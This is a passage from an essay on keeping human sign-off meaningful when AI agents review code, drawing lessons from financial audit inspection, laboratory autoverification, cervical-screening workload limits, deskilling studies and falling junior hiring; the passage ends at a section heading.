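Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors, who were often shareholders with no training in accounts. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it for all companies in 1900. Edinburgh's society of accountants received a royal charter in 1854, which gave its members the title "chartered accountant", and a body for England and Wales received one in 1880. The chartered bodies had trained and disciplined their members for decades by the late 1940s, when the law generally reserved company audits for qualified accountants.

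The courts were left to decide how much an auditor had to check. At the Kingston Cotton Mill, a manager had overstated the stock for years, and the auditors had taken his word for it. The Court of Appeal excused them in 1896, saying that an auditor was "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". Four decades later, about $19 million of the assets reported by the American drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out not to exist, including stock that its auditors had never gone to see. That fraud led American auditors to adopt a rule that they should attend stock counts.

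By then, US securities laws required audits for companies that sold shares to the public. At a hearing on what became the Securities Act of 1933, a senator asked Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. The profession largely regulated itself for nearly seventy years afterwards.

That ended with Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts in outside partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's staff shredded documents as an investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had already lost its clients and collapsed.

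Congress responded in July 2002 by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying one they know to be false. They can't check millions of transactions themselves, so many ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own departments. The company must also assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and auditors of larger companies give a separate opinion on those controls.

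Financial audits already affect some code review. Auditors who test a company's controls pick changes to the software that produces its accounts and ask for evidence that someone authorised and tested each one. An approval on a pull request is often part of that evidence, so it matters whether a person or an agent gave it.

### Who inspects the auditors?

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies and has inspired proposals for a similar body for AI. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 US-listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and read the files. They count an audit as deficient if the auditors didn't have enough evidence for their opinion when they signed it.

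In 2025, inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. The rates come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Their US firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market by value.

| Firms inspected | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
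| Other US firms outside the global networks, over 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Even large firms differ a lot. Flook (2026) reports a rate of 5% each for Deloitte and EY and 13% for KPMG, but 33% and 34% for the next two firms in size, Grant Thornton and BDO.

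The inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the share of all audits that are deficient is probably lower than 23%. An audit can also be deficient even when the accounts are right, as the Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, points out. The PCAOB's (2026) inspection report on Deloitte, which faulted three of 64 audits, makes the same distinction. But an auditor who signs with too little evidence has done the job badly, even if the accounts turn out to be right.

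George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, questions the improvement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), arguing that the inspectors may have become more lenient. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years. The Big Four's combined rate fell to 8%, when their earlier trend would have put it at 14% to 17%, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders don't know whether the board removed any.

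Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the rates had been falling before the change of leadership. But other signs point to a softer regulator. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research (2026) found that 28 of the cases about audits came before the chair left in July and five came afterwards. An international survey of audit regulators found slightly more audits with problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

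A company that inspected its own code approvers would have the same problem. If the approvers' failure rate fell from 20% to 8%, either the approvers or the inspectors could have changed. Planting defects would help the company tell which, because it would know the right answers in advance.

### The customer who pays for the audit

A company's shareholders and lenders rely on the audit, but the company pays for it and its managers deal with the auditor every day. An auditor who objects too often may lose the client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced this conflict of interest but did not remove it. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, the lead partner must hand over to someone else after five years, and the audit firm may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits.

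Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more thorough reform in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, though on pollution audits rather than financial ones. Factories there had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions, and auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show whether the payment or the repeated measurements mattered more.

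A software company also pays its own code approvers, but it can at least have someone outside the team choose them and repeat some of their checks.

### Can an audit become a ritual?

Michael Power, an accounting professor, made a broader complaint in *The Audit Society* (1997). During the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Because auditors can't inspect the work itself at that scale, they inspect the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations then reshape their work to leave a trail that auditors can follow. These audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", reassure people, and when something goes wrong anyway, people call for more audits.

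A company could turn code approval into such a ritual. If it requires an approval for every change, it will have a complete set of approvals for an auditor to count, and nobody has to find out whether any of them stopped a bad change.

Evidence suggests that financial audits do more than this. Private companies in the United States can usually choose whether to be audited, and Minnis (2011) found that lenders charged audited companies about 0.7 percentage points less interest. Healthier companies may be more likely to buy audits, which would explain part of the gap, but lenders also gave more weight to the figures when an auditor had checked them. Lamoreaux (2016) compared non-US auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments blocked inspections. Auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls.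 Inspection therefore seems to have changed what auditors did as well as what they wrote down.

Power's criticism is most convincing when people check only records. It is weaker when someone goes to the warehouse to check the stock, or when an inspector can tell from the file that nobody went.

### What AI has changed in audit firms

AI tools now help plan audits and do routine parts of them. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), gives examples such as summarising board meeting minutes and reading contracts to see how a company should record its revenue. AI can also go through every transaction instead of a sample. But the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that such a tool may reveal less about each item than traditional testing does. For example, an AI could read a shop's entire stock list and flag strange entries, but 60 visits to the shelves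 might still be better evidence that the stock exists.

Regulators have not let the partner who signs an audit shift any blame to the software. Auditing standards make the human auditor "always accountable", according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). Mark Babington, an FRC director, told auditors "You can't blame it on the box," according to Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*. In the United States, PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026).

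The FRC's guidance is more specific about what should happen before the partner signs. The firm tests each tool for a particular use, including unusual cases and known weaknesses, and considers retesting it after an update that changes how it performs. The person reviewing the output needs to know the subject and be aware of automation bias. They may also form their own view, for instance of what could be wrong with the accounts, and compare it with the AI's output. A tool that does well in tests may need less review.

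The guidance also allows a firm to use an AI procedure that makes more mistakes than the old one, if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material error. This is a sensible standard for AI code review too. An AI reviewer doesn't have to be better than a person at everything if the checks as a whole leave fewer serious defects.

KPMG told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, that AI made the work cheaper, and threatened to find another auditor unless the fee came down significantly, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). It got a 14% cut, according to The Hans India's *KPMG Pushes Auditor for Lower Fees*. This is only one negotiation, but KPMG's own clients may make the same argument. If fees generally fall as fast as AI saves time, none of that time will be left for more careful review.

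The big firms have also hired fewer graduates in Britain. Over about two years, KPMG's intake fell by a third, from 1,399 to 942, while Deloitte's fell by 18%, EY's by 11% and PwC's by 6%, based on figures in Accountancy Age's *The Big Four's new favourite grad is AI* (2025). The article names AI as one cause, along with offshoring and weak demand for consulting. Fortune (2025) reported that PwC's UK chief mainly blamed Britain's poor productivity, and that PwC planned to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by almost a third over three years. These numbers cover whole firms, including their tax and consulting businesses, so they don't show how many fewer auditors there will be.

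Other firms are changing the job rather than dropping it. ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026) reports that Deloitte redesigned its training for audit graduates in England and Wales from September 2026 because AI now does some of their former work. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Big Four Look Beyond Accountants to AI-Empowered Grads* (2026) reports that the Big Four in Australia want more graduates who know about technology, including some who didn't study accounting, and that an industry body expects the country to be short of 6,000 accountants by 2030.

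### Blood results that nobody reads before release

Laboratories have gone further than auditors in letting machines release results. Suppose an analyser measures a patient's potassium at 6.9, which is dangerously high, when it was 4.1 the day before. The patient may be very ill, or the nurse may have drawn a bad sample, since red blood cells leak potassium when they burst. A technologist used to check every result for problems like this.

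With autoverification, software applies a set of rules instead. It checks whether the analyser reported a fault, the sample shows signs of damage, the result is outside set limits, or the result differs too much from the patient's last one (a "delta check"). The software releases results that pass every rule and holds the rest for a technologist. It would hold the potassium result, and the technologist would probably ask for a fresh sample.

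The laboratory director signs off on the autoverification rules rather than on each result. American accreditation standards require the director to approve the use of autoverification and the laboratory to test it before use, every year, and after any change that could affect the rules. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advise laboratories to check every rule and to make sure that no patient's results are released during the checks. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (2022), Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues ran 720 test cases through their rules and then applied the rules to about 3.2 million real results.

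The share of results released without human review depends on the laboratory and on what is counted. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, the software passed 75.2% of 57,488 specimens. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* reports that better rules raised the rate in all 20 laboratories studied, but the lowest rate was still only 43%. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes one of the largest systems, which has 25,487 rules and checks about 250,000 reports a day but issues only about 80,000 automatically.

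Much of this variation arises because a sample often needs several tests. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports that the rules passed 71.1% of individual tests but only 21% of tubes, because one failed test holds back the whole tube. Laboratories run only a few blood clotting tests per sample, and *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* found that more than 90% of each test's results passed, as did about 79% of whole samples. The same arithmetic applies to code. If pull requests have ten parts each, and every part has an independent 90% chance of passing without human attention, a person will still have to look at 65% of the pull requests.

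The release rates are better documented than the accuracy of the released results. In the thyroid laboratory's trial, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the results that had passed and found none that the software should have held. This gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. A rate that high would mean about 850 mistakes among the 43,224 specimens released in the first three months of full use. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate, but reviewing the results can't reveal every kind of error. For example, if a nurse swaps the labels on samples from two healthy patients, both sets of results will look normal.

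Laboratories therefore also run control samples with known values through their analysers, usually every day. Several times a year, an outside body sends American laboratories samples whose values it has established but doesn't disclose. The laboratories must treat these like patients' samples, and a laboratory that keeps getting them wrong may have to stop offering the test. The planted-defect test that software companies could adopt works in the same way, but the laboratory version is compulsory and set by an outside body.

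Autoverification doesn't seem to have put many technologists out of work. American laboratories have complained for years that they can't find enough of them, so the time saved has probably gone mostly into handling more tests. The remaining work is harder on average because the software handles the routine results.

### How many slides can one person read?

Screening for cervical cancer is closer to code review, because a person has to search for something rare in mostly normal material. A slide may hold tens of thousands of cells, only a few of them abnormal. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some American laboratories paid technologists by the slide and let them rush through far more slides than they could examine properly. Women had died of cancers that an earlier test should have caught, and the next year Congress passed a law that led to strict limits on technologists' workloads.

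A technologist in the United States may read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to read that many. Technologists are not expected to reach this limit. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each technologist, based on their performance, and reconsiders it at least every six months. Someone more senior must reread at least 10% of the slides that a technologist found normal. Each technologist also takes an annual test on slides with known diagnoses.

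Automated imaging then made it unclear what counted as reading a slide. With a system that US regulators approved in 2003, a computer scans the slide and directs the technologist to the 22 areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If those all look normal, the technologist can stop there. If anything looks suspicious, they go through the whole slide. Regulators settled on weights for counting this work:

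| What the technologist does | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Looks only at the 22 areas | Half a slide |
| Reads the whole slide without the computer's help | One slide |
| Looks at the 22 areas, then reads the whole slide | One and a half slides |

Someone who looks only at the 22 areas on 100 slides and does both steps on another 33 has used 99.5 of their daily allowance of 100. That is 133 women's slides in a day, or about three and a half minutes per slide over eight hours.

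This may still be too many. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) had technologists work at increasing speeds with the imaging system, and their accuracy fell significantly when they read more than 100 slides a day. The study included only three technologists, but a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such systems average fewer than 70 a day. The computer shortened the search but didn't help people stay attentive for longer, so a limit that allows more slides because each one takes less time may be too high.

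The number of people who read slides has fallen since, mainly because a different test replaced much of the reading. A virus, HPV, causes nearly all cervical cancers. By the end of 2019 England's screening programme was testing every sample for HPV first, and its laboratories now usually prepare a slide only if they find the virus. Eight laboratories do the work that dozens once did. Something similar could happen to code approvers. Better AI reviewers might reduce their work gradually, but a different kind of check, such as a formal proof, could make much of it unnecessary where that check applies.

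### What a software company could copy

A company that lets an agent approve routine changes is in much the same position as a laboratory director and could test its rules the same way. Suppose the company requires a person to approve any change to what customers pay. Engineers would write changes designed to get past that rule: one that edits the tax calculation, one that alters a price in a settings file, and one that changes the rounding in a library the checkout uses. If the agent approved the third, the company would have found the gap before a real change got through it. The company would repeat the tests after every update and keep a switch that returns all approvals to people.

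Workload limits would need more adjustment because pull requests vary in size much more than slides do. The company could limit hours instead, or give more weight to larger changes and to those that need a full reading. It should set the limit by measuring each engineer's performance. If an engineer catches 30% of planted defects when reviewing 10 typical changes a day, 28% at 15, and 12% at 25, the limit for that engineer should be about 15. As with slides, if an AI points to suspicious lines, the company should measure again rather than automatically double the limit.

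Inspection may be the most useful practice to borrow, because it gives approvers a reason to collect evidence before they sign. Each month, someone outside the team would pick some approvals, mostly risky ones, and check, as the PCAOB does, whether the approver had enough evidence at the time. An engineer who worked out the tax on six well-chosen baskets could pass even if a defect later turned up somewhere else. Approving 922 lines in less than a minute, with no evidence of having looked at them earlier, would fail even if the code was perfect.

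The PCAOB's inspectors can ask that question because published standards describe what an auditor must do, such as attending the stock count. Software has very few such standards, so a company would first have to write down what counts as enough evidence for each kind of change. Its engineers would probably disagree about that, and it would be better for them to do so before a release goes wrong.

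## What skills would the role need, and how would people keep them?

An engineer with the time to examine a change and the authority to refuse it may still not know what to look for. The skills needed for sign-off are easiest to see in a change that has already got past an AI reviewer.

### A change that the AI reviewer passed

The example here is invented, but practitioners do complain that AI reviewers overlook this kind of bug. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. It quotes one practitioner who found that automated review catches style issues but misses problems such as "this will cause a race condition under load".

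The online shop sells gift cards. When a customer pays with one, the program locks the card's record so that no other checkout can use it, checks the balance, deducts the payment and unlocks the record. To make checkout faster, a coding agent moves the balance check ahead of the lock. The change is nine lines long, every test passes, and the AI reviewer reports no defects. But if a customer with a $50 card pays in two browser windows at once, both checkouts can read a balance of $50 before either deducts anything, and the customer can get $100 of goods. This is a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order.

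An engineer could have prevented it by stating more exactly what the software must do. The rule in the specification was that customers can't spend more than the balance on a card. It should have included "however many checkouts use the card at the same time", which would have given the agent a reason to test simultaneous checkouts. Someone in the finance team could have written the original rule, but adding that clause requires knowing that a program may serve many customers at once.

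The signer also has to judge whether a check could have found the error that matters. The shop's tests ran one checkout at a time, so they would have passed with or without the bug, and rerunning them 10,000 times wouldn't show whether it was there. A test that starts 50 checkouts on one card at once could expose it. The AI reviewer's clean report is also weak evidence, because the lock is in a different file and AI reviewers are worse at catching bugs that aren't visible in the changed lines.

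If nobody notices the bug before release, somebody will have to diagnose it, perhaps without help. Two weeks after release, the finance team finds several cards with a balance of minus $50, and the AI reviewer still finds nothing wrong with the code. The engineer looks up the orders for one card and sees two checkouts 30 milliseconds apart. The engineer guesses that both checkouts read the balance before either changed it, and tests this by adding a short pause between reading the balance and changing it. If the fault now happens every time, the engineer has found the cause.

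One missed race condition isn't enough to estimate how often the AI reviewer misses them, so the engineer has to measure the rate. They plant 20 race conditions among correct code changes, because a reviewer that flagged everything would otherwise look perfect. If the reviewer misses 13, its estimated miss rate is 65%, and the true rate is probably between 41% and 85%. Even 41% is higher than the 28% of all open-source bugs that the best AI reviewer missed in CRBugBench.

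With that figure, the engineer can correct the risk tier. The change looked harmless because it was short and only made checkout faster. A better rule would have someone who understands locking review any change to how the shop locks records about money.

Finally, the engineer may have to refuse approval the day before a big sale, when every automated check has passed and a manager wants the faster checkout. Doing this well takes technical knowledge as well as nerve, because an engineer who just feels uneasy is easy to overrule. They are in a stronger position if they can name the missing test, say that it will take an hour, and offer to release the faster checkout for every payment method except gift cards.

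Most of these skills depend on being able to read, write and debug code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that people who can't do this can't specify correct behaviour in enough detail, spot subtle defects in an agent's work, or step in when the agent fails. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" The shop's tax fix is a partial exception because knowledge of tax mattered most there, but someone still had to turn the tax rule into tests that could fail.

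### Why a better checker can leave people less able to check

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how much checking skill an organisation will choose to maintain. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They use "verification capacity" to mean people's ability to find a specified kind of error without the automated checker. Finding race conditions would be one capacity and finding tax errors another.

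They treat skill as a stock, like water in a leaking tank. If *K* is the skill an organisation has now, the skill it will have in the next period is

*q* × *K* + *u*

where *q* is the share that survives and *u* is what people gain from practice and training. In the main example, people lose 15% of their skill each period, and new practice or training starts to help one period later. A period has no fixed length.

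The next step turns skill into a chance of finding an error. People and the checker each contribute evidence, and the contributions add up. With the example's numbers, the chance of detection is

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

Here 0.25 is what people without special training would notice. *G* is the evidence from the checker, and it drops to zero when the checker fails. Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal curve. The 1.645 comes from allowing people to raise false alarms on 5% of sound work.

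In this formula, extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. Suppose training raises an organisation's skill from 2 units to 3. With the weakest of Gan and Gan's three checkers, detection rises from 68% to 76%. With the strongest, it rises only from 99.6% to 99.7%, so the training hardly seems worth paying for. Yet if the checker failed, the same training would raise detection from 44% to 56%.

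The organisation then weighs the cost of practice and training against the present and future harm from missed errors. Because the checker works most of the time, the organisation gives most weight to what skill adds while the checker is working. Gan and Gan calculated what organisations with each checker would do after a long period without a failure.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
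|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation finds 99.3% of errors in normal times but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the weakest checker, it finds 75.0% at the point of failure. People with no special training would find about 13%. The gap mostly closes within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding its skill at once, but the errors it missed in the meantime have already caused harm.

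The organisation in this example loses skill even though it foresees the loss and pays for all the harm that missed errors cause. Buying the strongest checker is still the right decision on average, because it then misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% with the weakest. If it paid for only part of the harm, it would keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that paid for 30% of the harm would find 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it paid for all of it.

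An organisation could decide that a low average isn't good enough and require its people to find at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the two weaker checkers, this requirement adds nothing to the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors, because the organisation would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest, it adds about 15%. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on whether the organisation could survive a bad spell, which an average doesn't show.

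### Why it is too late to train people after the checker fails

New training takes time to help. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, people lose 10% each period, and training that begins when the checker fails first helps four periods later. If the organisation starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To stay at 1 or above throughout, it must start with

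1 / 0.9<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1.372

or about 37% more than it needs. If training took twelve periods instead of four, it would have to start with about 3.2. It could hold less in reserve if trained people were already due to join, or if checking by hand during the failure kept everyone in practice.

Sometimes an organisation can wait for its AI reviewer to come back. The online shop could stop merging changes for a day, so its engineers would need little reserve skill. It could also tell them to be more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's example, when the strongest checker fails, people find 21.5% of errors if they accept false alarms on 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they accept them on 20%. But a company that has to repair a security hole within hours can't wait or hold up a fifth of its good changes.

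### What the model assumes

The numbers in the example are illustrative, not estimates from a real organisation. Gan and Gan assume that the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, which no company would accept from a paid service. The figure is easier to defend if "unavailable" includes work that the checker can't handle. The shop's engineers may already have almost no checker for race conditions, even though the service is running normally. If the company uses the AI reviewer's overall score to decide how much practice to fund, its engineers will keep too little skill at finding these bugs.

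The model also assumes that people and the checker supply independent evidence. This assumption fails when automation bias leads engineers to look only where the AI points, so the real benefit of combining them may be smaller. Some tools instead make an expert's knowledge more valuable, for example by collecting the logs needed for a diagnosis. A better tool of that kind could give a company more reason to maintain its engineers' skills.

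Two further assumptions are that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that people know when it has failed. A large system change might both introduce errors and make the checker less reliable, in which case the reserve should be bigger. If the checker gets worse without anyone noticing, the problem is harder to deal with because nobody starts rebuilding. Regular tests with planted defects would help reveal the decline.

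The reserve calculation needs fewer assumptions than the prediction about better checkers. Even if AI has not reduced anyone's skill so far, a company can use the calculation once it knows how much skill it needs, how fast people forget and how long training takes.

### Do people really lose the skill?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%).

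A fall of that size matters to patients, but the study can't show that the doctors had lost skill. The patients, the season or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The doctors may also have been just as able but less careful without the AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial's measure was the number of procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

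| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, neither group of doctors did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors did their unassisted procedures while still using AI for others, and the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial also can't rule out a real loss, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

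AI might help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors and relied on existing records.

Airline pilots are another common comparison. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. That is discouraging for code review, which is almost entirely thinking. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total experience did. But these studies didn't assign practice at random, and pilots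 who enjoy flying by hand may both practice more and be better at it.

None of this evidence is about people who review code. To study them, Gan and Gan suggest giving a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing each team without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get replacement training, to show whether it prevents any loss of skill.

### What developers learn when AI helps

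The best experiment on programmers studied learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The shop's gift card bug comes from that kind of program. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and a random half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

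The developers with the assistant scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. In the recordings, developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may explain why. An engineer who later has to diagnose a fault unaided needs that experience.

How developers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Another four kept asking it to find or check their errors, took the longest and averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more however they used it.

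The study lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterward, so it can't show what months of work with agents would do. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, an old model, and today's agents leave the developer with less to do. Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. Anthropic sells coding agents, so the result is a little more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

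*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, which could explain part of the difference.

### Does shallow review make later review worse?

Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop that many practitioners fear, in which reviewers who have too much to read start to skim. They then learn less about the code and get less practice at finding bugs, so their next review is worse even if they have time for it. Their colleagues also get less useful feedback and become weaker programmers, which makes them weaker reviewers too.

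The paper also warns that engineers who leave the details to AI and concentrate on design may gradually stop understanding how the code works, even if they review the design carefully. If so, the shift towards higher-level concerns that most of Newman and colleagues' reviewers reported could cause problems later.

These are claims to test rather than findings. Agarwal and colleagues built their theory from public posts, some of which AI may have written. Language models also did the first sorting of the material, although the researchers worked out the causes and effects themselves.

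Their data from GitHub are less gloomy. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for changes written by people. But in 40% of agent-written changes, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the code, compared with 22% for human-written changes. The data also can't show how carefully anyone read the code.

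### The missing junior loop

Even if today's engineers keep their skills, they will eventually retire, and nobody may be ready to replace them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Beginners used to learn by doing routine work that somebody had to do anyway. If agents do that work more cheaply, companies stop hiring beginners, and some years later there are too few experts to check the agents.

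In their model, the rate at which people gain expertise depends on

*T*<sub>e</sub><sup>γ</sup> × (*T*<sub>m</sub> + σ*T*<sub>sim</sub>)<sup>1−γ</sup>

where *T*<sub>e</sub> is time in education, *T*<sub>m</sub> is time doing real work and *T*<sub>sim</sub> is time in simulated practice. The fidelity σ runs from 0, for useless simulation, to 1, for simulation as good as the real thing. The higher γ is, the more theory matters. Existing expertise also fades, as in Gan and Gan's model.

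Because the formula multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other. For a mostly practical skill (γ = 0.3), beginners who do half as much real work and have no simulation gain expertise 38% more slowly. Doubling their classroom time still leaves them 24% slower than before. With no practice of any kind, they gain nothing, however much they study. This result is too strong to take literally, but it's hard to imagine someone learning to diagnose the gift card bug only from lectures.

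*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* points out that the damage would take years to appear. A developer who learned too little in 2025 would not normally take on senior design work until 2030 or later, and by then a company could not quickly fix the problem.

### Are companies hiring fewer beginners?

Fewer young people are getting jobs in occupations that AI could affect. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no such gap. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

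Those figures cover all exposed occupations, including customer service. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022. Employment of older developers in the same companies grew by 6% to 12%.

The change is sharper in South Korea. Its big technology companies used to recruit new engineers in yearly groups, but *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that the leading ones have stopped and now hire experienced engineers. IT job postings fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of the postings were entry-level. According to the paper, it is hard to show that AI caused this.

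A weak job market could explain the fall in hiring. When companies stop hiring, people who already have jobs mostly keep them, and people looking for their first job are hurt most. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research arguing that this explains some of the apparent effect of AI.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested the idea against earlier recessions. By the end of 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to older workers and other industries. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for 2008–09, long before generative AI. But in the earlier recessions older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, and this time they apparently did not. Meng and Chen conclude that their data cannot show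 whether AI caused the fall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations, or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, which a general slump wouldn't obviously explain. However, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they adjust for how many workers have degrees. With all the adjustments together, it is 8 points and no longer clearly different from zero. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT was released.

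There is also contrary evidence. Meng and Chen cite a Danish study that found no special decline in young people's employment at workplaces that had adopted AI, and another study that linked use of GitHub's Copilot to more hiring of junior software engineers.

AI has probably contributed to the fall in hiring of beginners, but nobody can yet say how much. Whatever the cause, beginners who aren't hired learn nothing on the job, which could reduce the supply of future experts. The remedy does depend on the cause, though. If a weak economy is to blame, hiring should recover without help, but it may not if companies have stopped hiring beginners because agents do their work.

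### Required hours and unaided drills

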